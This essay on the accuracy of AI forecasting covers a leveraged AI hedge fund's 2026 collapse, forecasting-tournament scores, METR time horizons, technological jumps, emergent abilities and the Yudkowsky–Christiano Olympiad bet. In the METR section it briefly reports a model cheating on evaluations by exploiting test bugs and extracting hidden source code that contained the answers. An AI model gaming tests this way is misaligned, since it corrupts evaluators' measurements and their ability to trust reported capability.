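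Aschenbrenner had no experience as an investor. He started his fund with about $225 million from backers including the founders of the payments company Stripe, according to *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund lost most of its value* (Stanciuc, 2026). By October 2025 the fund had grown to $1.5 billion, according to *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy* (Goldman, 2025).

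The fund didn't need AGI to arrive by any particular date. Aschenbrenner reasoned that stronger AI would require enormous numbers of chips, data centres and power plants, and that investors would see the orders long before they saw AGI. He bought shares in memory-chip makers such as SK Hynix and SanDisk, data-centre operators such as CoreWeave, and power suppliers. He also bought a stake in Anthropic, which was then private, and bet against software companies such as Adobe. This was a sensible way to deal with AGI's distant date, because it turned his forecast into one that prices could confirm within a year or two.

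For a while the fund's returns were very high. Blockworks' *Friday Charts* reported that it was up about 270% after fees for 2026 by the end of May, and more than 1,000% since its launch. The Decoder reported a gain of 439% for the year by the end of June.

In July 2026 AI shares fell sharply as investors began to doubt that spending on AI infrastructure would pay off. On 24 July Aschenbrenner told clients that the fall was a good time to add money. *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026) describes the week that followed. His fund had borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of its own. Some of its largest holdings dropped 30%, and the semiconductor industry had its worst month since 2002. Rival traders had worked out what the fund owned and bet against those shares, expecting it would have to sell.

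Banks then made margin calls, demanding that the fund put up more money or repay part of its loans because the assets behind them had lost value. The fund sold shares to meet the calls, which pushed prices down further. Aschenbrenner tried to raise cash from private holdings, including $3.5 billion of the Anthropic stake, but the deal fell through. Before markets opened on 30 July, Ken Griffin's investment firm Citadel bought most of the fund's public shares at more than 10% below market value, and Aschenbrenner repaid the lenders.

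That day he wrote to investors that the fund had lost 67% in July but was still up 80% for the year, and that it no longer used borrowed money. He also admitted that the fund had come unacceptably close to permanently losing its clients' capital (Sen and Saini, 2026). The fund was investing again within about a week, with a $400 million bet. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that the US Securities and Exchange Commission had subpoenaed banks for information on the fund's trading. The subpoenas don't imply that anyone broke the law.

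A later investor letter reported a loss of 65% after fees for the third quarter and a gain of 88.5% for the year through September, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel*. These figures are consistent with the earlier gain of 439%, which would turn $100 into $539 before a 65% loss reduced it to $189. They don't reflect a further fall in AI shares in October.

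Only clients who had invested by the start of January earned the 88.5%, and anyone who joined at the start of July lost 65%. Roytburg puts the fund's peak at $45 billion, but $1.5 billion growing by 439% would reach only about $8 billion. Much of the peak was therefore probably money that clients had added recently. If so, the fund may have lost more dollars in July than it had made since 2024, despite its excellent published return for the year.

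### How a correct view can ruin its holder

The fund's troubles came from borrowing. Suppose an investor has $100, borrows $300 and buys $400 of shares at $100 each. The lender requires the investor's own money to be at least 20% of the value of the shares, so each time the price falls by 10%, the investor has to sell shares and repay debt to get back to 20%. The table ignores interest and assumes that every sale gets the full market price.

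| Share price | Value of shares held | Debt | Investor's own money | Shares the investor must sell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $400 | $300 | $100 | None |
| $90 | $360 | $300 | $60 | $60 worth |
| $81 | $270 | $240 | $30 | $120 worth |
| $72.90 | $135 | $120 | $15 | $60 worth |

After the last sale, the investor has $75 of shares and $60 of debt. If the price then recovers to $100, the shares are worth $103 and the investor has $43 left after subtracting the debt, a 57% loss even though the share price is back where it started. Refusing to sell would have been worse, because at $72.90 the original holding would be worth $292, less than the $300 debt.

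Now suppose the investor was right all along and the price eventually doubles to $200. How much the investor ends up with depends mostly on the loan:

| Borrowed at the start | Forced sales on the way | Final wealth if the price doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | $200 |
| $100 | None | $300 |
| $300 | Three | $146 |

All three investors had the same correct forecast, but the boldest did worst. To choose the size of a bet, an investor needs to judge both where prices will end up and how far they might fall first, which is a separate skill from understanding AI. BigGo Finance's *Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness Posts 65% Q3 Loss but Remains Up 88.5%* (2026) quotes the new rule Aschenbrenner later adopted: "Volatility, yes; existential risk, even if we are totally wrong, never."

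His case resembles the one Shleifer and Vishny described, except that banks withdrew their money, whereas in the theory clients do. The Decoder points out that the AI infrastructure build-out he predicted is happening, and some of the shares recovered soon after he sold. But the July fall reflected doubts about whether the spending would earn a return, and someone who forecasts AI capabilities well can still misjudge that.

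Citadel could profit from the deal without a view on AI. It had cash in a week when cash was scarce, and a buyer who pays 10% less than the market price makes 11% if the price stays where it is.

### Betting against AI shares

People who think investors expect too much from AI face the same problem in reverse. They can sell short, which means borrowing shares, selling them and hoping to buy them back for less. Suppose a short seller expects a 30% fall and sells at $100. If the price doubles to $200 before falling 30%, it ends at $140. The seller was right about the fall but has lost $40 a share, and might have faced a margin call long before the fall began.

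Michael Burry, known for betting against US subprime mortgages before the 2007 financial crisis, has made one of the most prominent bets of this kind. In November 2025 his fund, Scion Asset Management, disclosed a $1.1 billion bet against the chip designer Nvidia and the software company Palantir (Fortune, 2025). Palantir was then worth $450 billion, about 100 times its expected revenue for the year.

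The bet consisted of put options, which gain value when a share price falls. Such disclosures give the value of the shares the options cover, which can be many times what the fund paid for the options. They omit the price at which the options start to pay and their expiry date. Readers therefore can't work out Burry's profit or loss from the disclosure, and even a large fall in either share would have earned him nothing if it came after the options expired.

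The traders who bet against Aschenbrenner's holdings in July 2026 succeeded more clearly, since some of those shares lost 30% of their value. But they were forecasting that one heavily indebted fund would have to sell, which didn't require a view on when AGI will arrive.

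## How accurate has the consensus on AI been?

Market prices are hard to translate into AI forecasts, so the best evidence on the accuracy of the consensus comes from recorded predictions whose deadlines have passed. Only a few sets of these exist, each from a different kind of crowd, and none covers many more than 150 questions.

### Crowds before ChatGPT

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of AI performance on four benchmarks from Hypermind, a forecasting platform. The best system then solved about 7% of MATH, a set of competition problems for secondary-school students. Forecasters expected the top score to reach about 13% by the end of June 2022 and about 50% in 2025, but it reached 50% in June 2022. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, they expected 57% and the result was 68%.

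Both results fell outside the ranges the crowd had considered 90% likely. Progress was slower than the crowd expected on only one of the four benchmarks, a test of whether image classifiers can resist deliberately misleading pictures, and the difference there was small. Overall, the crowd had expected much slower progress than occurred, but Steinhardt, a specialist, admitted that his own guesses had been worse because he had expected even slower progress.

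Metaculus users did better, at least against a weak benchmark. Metaculus staff analysed the site's resolved AI questions, 64 with yes-or-no answers and 88 asking for a quantity or a date. They scored the quantity and date questions with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which extends the Brier score to quantities. For every possible threshold, it takes the Brier score of the forecast that the answer will be below that threshold, then averages the results. Lower is better for both scores.

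| | Yes-or-no questions (Brier) | Quantities and dates (CRPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Community prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Knowing nothing | 0.25 | 0.172 |

"Knowing nothing" means answering 50% every time, or spreading the probability evenly over the whole range. Critics had called the yes-or-no forecasts near chance, citing a score of 0.237 on a subset of the questions. Metaculus replied with a simulation in which a perfectly calibrated crowd making the same forecasts scored worse than 0.207 almost a quarter of the time, because so many of the questions were close calls. The simulation is a fair defence of the crowd's calibration, but similar aggregates scored about 0.12 in Sevilla's test of 899 Metaculus questions on all subjects, so either AI questions are harder than most or the crowd knows less about them.

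The Metaculus Prediction, which extremizes the crowd's forecasts (makes them more confident), did better than the plain median on yes-or-no questions and slightly worse on quantities. A Metaculus researcher explained in the comments that the crowd had been overconfident on the AI quantities it got most wrong, and that extremizing made this worse. Extremizing a forecast of when AGI will arrive would carry the same risk.

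### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The most thorough test of experts and superforecasters on AI began in the summer of 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting and discussing threats to humanity from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, in four stages. The institute rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

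By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Four of these concerned AI benchmarks or competitions: MATH, MMLU, QuALITY (a reading comprehension test with long passages), and the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
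| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off on all four results. The product of the experts' four probabilities is about 65 times the product of the superforecasters'. That would be strong evidence in the experts' favour if the results were unrelated, but rapid improvement in language models drove all of them. If the four results are treated as a single surprise, the evidence favours the experts by only about three to one.

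The experts' advantage did not extend to the rest of the tournament. Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, and the difference was not statistically significant. On climate technology, the superforecasters were closer:

| Outcome in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
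| CO₂ captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

In both fields, the experts expected more change than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture. The AI and climate experts were different people, but specialists may generally expect more change in their own field than outsiders do. If so, the tournament's AI results are weaker evidence for trusting experts than they seem, because the same tendency would produce errors in a field that stalls.

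### A trend line as a competitor

The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than the individual forecasts by roughly one standard deviation. If individual scores follow a bell curve, that would move an average forecaster to about the 84th percentile, which fits the usual advantage of a crowd over its members. Ordinary educated people scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

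But the participants had trouble beating formulas that involve no judgement. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with one formula that assumes nothing will change and another that extends the current trend. Individual forecasters beat neither. The median forecast showed weak signs of beating the no-change formula but did not beat trend extrapolation.

This is partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly, and both formulas are nearly certain to do well on those. Even so, the result means that a dissenting forecaster has to beat the formulas as well as the consensus. If someone beats the consensus by arguing that a trend will continue, extending the trend line would have done as well, and the forecaster deserves credit only for trusting the trend when others didn't. Evidence of better judgement would have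 to come from cases where the trend broke and the forecaster had said it would.

### Does short-run accuracy reveal whom to trust on the long run?

The institute hoped to use the resolved questions to judge the participants' views about the rest of the century. But the correlations between participants' accuracy and the probabilities they had given to various catastrophes by 2100 were close to zero, and none were statistically significant. People who worried a lot about extinction were about as accurate on the near-term questions as people who worried little.

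If all 169 people were in the comparison, a correlation above about 0.15 would have been statistically significant, so a strong link is unlikely. The comparison could still have missed a moderate link, because 38 questions measure a person's skill only roughly, and that noise pulls any correlation towards zero.

A larger set of questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on AI risk, will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The evidence will favour the experts by nine to one if he does, but the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to one (0.99 / 0.91) if he doesn't.

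### The 2025 AI Digest survey

Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI progress for general readers, asked people to forecast how the year would end. Most of the 421 respondents came through its newsletter and its posts on X. They followed AI closely, and half of them expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed the answers:

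| Question | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges that contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-Bench Verified: real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench: professional cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
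| FrontierMath: extremely hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

The last column shows how often the answer fell within the ranges that some respondents considered 80% likely to contain it. Across the five benchmarks, 81% of the ranges contained the answer, very close to the expected 80%. (Epoch AI raised the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% after publication, so the share for that row may be out of date.) However, good calibration across people is not quite the same as good calibration across questions, because a single surprising result can make a hundred people wrong at once.

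The two nearly perfect medians are less exact than they look. The RE-Bench outcome comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the benchmark's seven tasks, and stronger, untested models might have scored higher. Some respondents also forecast RE-Bench scores above 1.82, the average of the maximum scores listed for the seven tasks in the survey's background material. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on FrontierMath in the company's own tests. Epoch AI, whose tests determined the outcome used to judge the forecasts, later found that o3 scored about 19%.

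On Cybench, where the median was 20 points too low, some respondents noted that the tasks were hard and didn't extend the existing trend. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores because skill at hacking would attract scrutiny. On SWE-Bench Verified, the median was seven points too high. Respondents reasoned that companies optimize their models for that benchmark and that scores rise quickly once they start to climb. Both arguments were sound, and Epoch AI's analysis could not fully explain why scores stopped near 81%, even though different models had together solved 87% of the problems.

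The same writer had expected faster progress on FrontierMath than the crowd did. In May 2025 he expected the best score to be clearly above 50% by December, and he thought 75% was a reasonable forecast. He now suspects he read too much into o3.

The survey also covered the risk levels that OpenAI assigns to its own models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating from low to medium for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for a rise from medium to high for biological, chemical and similar weapons. Many respondents doubted that AI could give a novice real help in making such weapons. All three ratings rose. The average Brier score for these forecasts is 0.258, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, though three related questions are weak evidence of skill. The survey also asked about a fourth category, persuasion, but OpenAI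 dropped it, so that question could not be scored.

### Why the revenue forecast was half the true figure

The $4.7 billion starting figure included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, several months before respondents answered. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic had reached a combined $6.4 billion by the end of that year. The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the outdated figure, and the same growth from $6.4 billion would give $21.8 billion. The outdated figure can therefore explain about half of the error, measured as a ratio. The rest came from underestimating growth, since revenue rose about 4.8-fold in 2025 and many respondents had extrapolated from two- or threefold growth a year.

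Misreading the question probably played a small part. Some respondents may have confused annualized revenue, which is the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, with the year's total, which is lower in a growing company. But of the 33 respondents who explained their answers, nine clearly referred to annualized revenue and only two to the year's total.

The respondents overestimated public concern about AI by roughly a factor of three. The few who forecast more than 5% expected job losses and safety concerns to cause a sharp rise. People who think about AI a lot may be especially bad at guessing how much others think about it.

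### Who did best?

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher known for her work on AI timelines, came third out of 421 respondents. Peter Wildeford, who regularly ranks near the top in forecasting contests, came 14th. Both had strong reputations beforehand, so luck is a less likely explanation than it would be for unknown forecasters who ranked as high. But we'd need to know how every respondent with a comparable reputation ranked before concluding that reputation predicts accuracy.

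People's AI timelines did not predict how accurately they answered the benchmark questions. Those who expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030 averaged −0.014, and those who expected it later averaged 0.059, where higher is better. The difference is tiny compared with the range of scores, about −6 to 2, and was not statistically significant (p = 0.39).

The group with short timelines tended to forecast higher benchmark scores, but a forecaster can expect scores to rise quickly and still think AGI is far off. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize and expects AGI to take decades, disagree largely about how much a high benchmark score indicates progress towards AGI. A year of benchmark results can't resolve that disagreement, so beating the consensus on test scores is little evidence that a forecaster's date for AGI is better.

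### The expert panel's forecasts for 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel made its latest forecasts of AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Assuming that AGI arrives this century, the median expert's date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, and the median superforecaster's was 2047. Nobody can score these dates yet, but the panel also forecast METR's time horizon, which can be checked much sooner.

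The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and members of the public to predict the longest 80% time horizon that any AI would achieve by the end of 2026. When the survey opened, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert said 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR reported an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. For the expert median to be right, the record could rise by only about 10% in the nearly eight months left in the year.

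The forecast was plausible when people made it, since going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between late April and December implies a doubling about every seven months, close to the average pace from 2019 to 2025. But the pace had since increased. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, which would have meant about 6.4 hours by the end of the year. A forecaster who extended that faster trend would have been well above the panel's medians.

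People who follow the measurements closely made a similar mistake. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in January that the 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, and she went higher in case progress had sped up. By early March, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and she considered her forecast much too low. METR's estimate was rough, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

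Comparing the panel's forecast with anything after May is harder, because METR had nearly run out of long tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only five of METR's 228 tasks take humans 16 hours or more. Cheating added to the problem. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in the tests or broke the rules of the tasks more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. In one case the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. According to Metavert, the model's 50% horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered none of these figures reliable.

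Later models' time horizons can also be estimated from their scores on a broader index of AI capabilities. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that this conversion gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model on 1 September 2026, almost eight times what the panel expected for the end of the year. The panel's experts forecast that AI would reach eight hours at 80% success in 2030, while superforecasters said 2028 and the public said 2037. If the conversion is right, AI passed that mark in 2026. But the conversion extrapolates well beyond the range where METR's tests were reliable, and Naam cites the estimate to attack it.

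Possible errors in the human completion times also make the exact horizons uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons to allow for such errors. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3, so a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes could be anywhere from 1.3 to 7.1 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so forecasts of how fast horizons grow are safer to score than forecasts of their exact length.

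Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor may not always be equally hard, either. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that AI systems have about as much trouble with 30-minute tasks as with two-minute ones, while longer tasks get steadily harder. So going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A forecaster who knew this in 2025 would have had good reason to expect the doublings to slow down, but they didn't.

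### Errors in one direction and errors in both

Early forecasts of language models' test scores shared a large error. Hypermind's crowd in 2021 and the superforecasters and experts in 2022 had different members and incentives, but every group's forecasts for MATH and MMLU were too low, so pooling them would also have produced a forecast that was too low. A dissenter could have beaten any of these groups on those two benchmarks by expecting faster progress, without knowing which company would make the breakthrough or how.

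Expecting faster progress in general would have helped much less in 2025. On the four benchmarks in the AI Digest survey with percentage scores, the median forecasts were off by +7.1, −20, −12.6 and −0.7 points, or 6.6 points too low on average. Adding 6.6 points to every forecast, the best uniform correction in hindsight, would have cut the typical error (root mean square) from 12.3 points to 10.5. Nearly three-quarters of the squared error came from differences between benchmarks, which a uniform correction can't reduce. A better forecaster would have had to know that scores would rise quickly on Cybench but not on SWE-Bench Verified.

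The improvement may not mean that the consensus learned from its mistakes, because the crowds differed in other ways. The survey respondents were enthusiasts who already expected rapid progress, and they forecast one year ahead. The tournament's participants included many generalists and forecast up to three years ahead. Test scores also can't exceed 100%, so a forecast of 88% can be at most 12 points too low.

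Revenue has no such ceiling, and even the enthusiasts' revenue forecasts were far too low. Within three weeks, the LEAP panel's time-horizon forecast was also on course to be too low. The panel has also raised its broader expectations. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, the institute asked members to rate how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

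Forecasters should respond to news, so one upward revision is no sign of bias. A long series of them would be, because forecasters who can foresee that their next revision will be upwards should raise their forecasts now. The superforecasters were more sceptical than the experts in 2022, and their views later moved about twice as far.

The errors may go the other way on work that is hard to check automatically. Naam compares the 26.7-hour estimate with OpenAI's and Google's figures for the tasks their own staff give to AI. His ratios imply 80% horizons of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He discusses an objection that some of these tasks may be impossible. If more than a fifth were, no system could reach 80% success at any task length.

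METR's researchers have begun to measure this kind of work. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, with longer and more open-ended tasks. In one test, described by Newsroom America, models had to design new ways of evaluating AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. METR nonetheless rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. LEAP's definition of AGI covers every mainly non-physical occupation, including those that depend on this sort of judgement. Its experts could therefore be forecasting much too slow a rise in time horizons and still be roughly right about 2050.

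## Can anyone foresee a sudden jump in AI capability?

A forecaster can extend a trend without predicting when any particular event will happen. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), for example, puts AI systems on a single capability scale and finds that the best ones have improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Continuing that trend gives a score of about 4.4 by October 2028. Someone who expects a capability jump has to predict a break from the trend, and that forecast is of little use unless it includes the timing and size of the break.

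Scoring rules reward the date heavily. Suppose a benchmark jumps exactly once in ten years, and forecasters state the chance of a jump in each year:

| Forecast | Total log score |
|---|---|
| 1% every year | −4.7 |
| 10% every year | −3.3 |
| 50% in one chosen year and 5% in the others, and the choice is right | −1.2 |
| The same, but the choice is wrong | −4.1 |

Knowing how often jumps happen is useful on its own. Naming the year of a jump is more useful only if the forecaster picks the right year more than about 29% of the time, compared with 10% for a random guess.

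### How often do technologies jump?

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, measures a jump by how many years ahead of the past trend it came. For example, if a technology that has been gaining two units a year goes from 600 to 800 units in five years, it has made 100 years of progress at the old rate, so the jump is 95 years.

The researchers examined 38 trends, such as ship size and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. Twenty had at least one jump worth ten or more years of progress. Twelve (32%) had a jump worth at least a century that clearly broke a well-formed trend. The researchers consider these figures a loose upper bound because they picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. The post *a prior for technological discontinuities* also arrived at 32%. Someone on the AI Impacts side replied that some of the post's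 categories, such as robotics, contain many technologies, so a category can easily include a jump even if jumps in any one technology are rare.

This is hard to turn into a yearly probability for AI. The average trend had 0.001 of these large, clear jumps per year, but 1.4% of new data points were such jumps. For an AI benchmark with ten new data points a year, the yearly chance of a jump is 0.1% using the first rate and about 13% using the second.

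The definition is also very strict for a field that moves this fast, so advances that feel sudden to people in the field can fall far short of it. If METR's time horizon doubles every seven months, ten years of progress is about 17 doublings, or more than a 100,000-fold increase. AI Impacts found no ten-year jump in chess programs' ratings between 1984 and 2018, or in image recognition in 2012, when the neural network AlexNet won a contest by a wide margin and helped start the deep-learning boom.

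Smaller jumps are common. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, studied 1.74 million electronic components and counted an advance whenever the best products improved by more than about 26% between observations, usually a year apart. In the 29 capabilities they examined most closely, 78% of episodes of advance lasted a single year. They also tried to forecast advances in 204 capabilities. Forecasts that included 20 market measures, such as competition between manufacturers, were no better than forecasts that used only the history of the best products.

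### Jumps that someone could have seen coming

Some historical jumps happened when a steady trend crossed a threshold. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, uses the intercontinental missile as an example. In 1957 the top speed for delivering a weapon across the Atlantic rose from a few hundred knots to about 10,000. An unpowered missile has to travel at roughly 7,000 knots to get that far, so the first one to cross the ocean was bound to break the record by a wide margin. Anyone tracking rocket range could have calculated the size of the jump from physics and estimated its date from the trend. Aeroplanes had also been getting faster for years, but this did not affect the transatlantic speed record until 1919, when they could first fly far enough to cross.

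Other jumps had no such warning. Over a thousand years, explosives had improved from about half the power of TNT to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons, which depended on recently discovered physics, were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. In superconductivity, nearly everyone in the field wrongly thought the leading theory ruled out superconductors that worked at more than about 30 degrees above absolute zero, until a material discovered in 1987 worked at over 90.

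### Are language models' sudden abilities real?

The debate about jumps in language models has mostly concerned emergent abilities. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines these as abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack, so nobody could predict them by extrapolating from the smaller models. For example, the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a simple arithmetic test, but the score rose sharply in the version with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

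People also misjudged which abilities models would gain by getting larger. Even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the model's design might be the cause. Google's PaLM later did much better than chance without the major design changes they had proposed, mainly because it was larger.

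Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an addition problem has a five-digit answer, and the model gets credit only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵.

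| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 90% | 59% |

The steps on the left are equal, but on the right the ability seems to appear suddenly. A 100-question test would probably not detect the 0.2%. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit, GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly with size, and when they asked more questions, even the small versions did better than chance. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities others had identified in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gives partial credit.

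This makes some of the jumps predictable, though they still matter, because someone who needs a correct sum has no use for four correct digits. By the same reasoning as for missiles, a forecaster who knew that accuracy per digit was rising by 20 points with each generation could have predicted when the whole-answer score would rise sharply and how high it would go.

Some jumps in ability are hard to foresee. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models and compared their test scores with their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. On MMLU and three other tests of exam questions or mathematics, every model did no better than guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2, and then scores began to climb. The threshold remained when they repeated the analysis on the two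 exam tests with two smoother scores, although one of those scores had improved somewhat before it. Loss falls fairly predictably as models grow, so someone who knows an ability's threshold can estimate when a larger model will cross it, but nobody knows the threshold until some model has crossed it.

A smooth average can also hide many small jumps. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) splits a model's loss into its loss on individual examples and finds abrupt improvements at different times, which average out in the total.

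The best evidence that someone can predict when a jump will happen comes from small models. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 tiny language models that differed only in their random starting point. Each one abruptly learned to continue a sequence it had seen earlier in the text. Shortly before that, each formed a simpler component that looks back at the previous word. Howe used the appearance of that component to forecast when the ability would arrive, about 15% of the training run ahead. The forecast ranges contained the true time in all 15 models held back for testing, and in 19 of 20 new models with a different design or a different artificial language. Watching the loss gave almost no warning.

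Howe's method requires knowing what comes before the ability. Howe prevented ten models from learning the ability and trained them on a language where looking at the previous word was useful for other reasons. The component still formed in all ten, so the simple rule gave ten false alarms. A rule that combined two signals gave none. Nobody has identified a comparable precursor for winning a mathematics contest. The method also predicts timing in training steps, so a public forecaster would still have to guess when a company will start the training run.

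By November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) had concluded that the way tests are scored explains some reported jumps but not all. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says researchers still disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are. One of its examples is a jump in adding large numbers that came from prompting models to work step by step, which a forecaster who looked only at model size would have missed.

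### Yudkowsky and Christiano on Olympiad gold

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, expects progress to be abrupt, while Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects it to be smoother. In 2021 they looked for events to which they would assign different probabilities, and had trouble finding any that would be settled soon. One they found was whether AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

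Christiano set out the terms of his bet with Yudkowsky in early 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the International Mathematical Olympiad would reach the gold standard, under the contest's time limits, in at least one year from 2022 to 2025. He gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, usually the sixth, in at least one of those years. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%" for the technical ability existing by the end of 2025, and Christiano eventually treated this as exactly 16%.

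On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached a gold-medal score on the International Math Olympiad. According to *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025), the model had the same two 4.5-hour sessions as human contestants, worked without tools or the internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Christiano confirmed the result for the Manifold market that tracked the bet.

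Christiano had said beforehand that if AI succeeded, Yudkowsky would earn one "bit" of credit for having given the event twice the probability that Christiano had. If AI had failed, the evidence would have favoured Christiano by only 1.1 to one (92% against 84%). Christiano also expected that a success would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and of a very abrupt takeoff from 30% to 50%. But he thought the bet would be weak evidence about whether trends are reliable, because theorem proving had almost no trend to extrapolate. Yudkowsky stressed that they had settled on this question only after he had named several events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years before AI ends the world.

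The bet is weaker evidence for abrupt progress than it looks. Yudkowsky also thought gold was unlikely, though less so than Christiano did. The step to gold was also smaller by the time it happened, because an AI had reached the silver standard a year earlier, a result Christiano had said wouldn't surprise him. The models that won gold in 2025 all failed the sixth problem, so that contest didn't count against Christiano's 4% forecast.

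Yudkowsky may not have been the dissenter. A commenter thought most people in deep learning would go higher than his 16%, and Christiano replied that this made him uneasy about the bet. Soon after the terms appeared, a trader on Manifold pushed the price down from 58% to 40% and thought it was still too high. A forecast of 40% would have earned a log score of −0.9, against −1.8 for Yudkowsky and −2.5 for Christiano. Superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament were at 2.3% and 8.6%. But the Manifold market was new and used play money, and one trader could move its price by 18 points, so that price is weak evidence of a consensus.

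*I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* named both an achievement and a deadline, and its prediction was correct. A bet like this shows that the bettor thought the event was more likely than the odds implied, though they may still have considered it unlikely.

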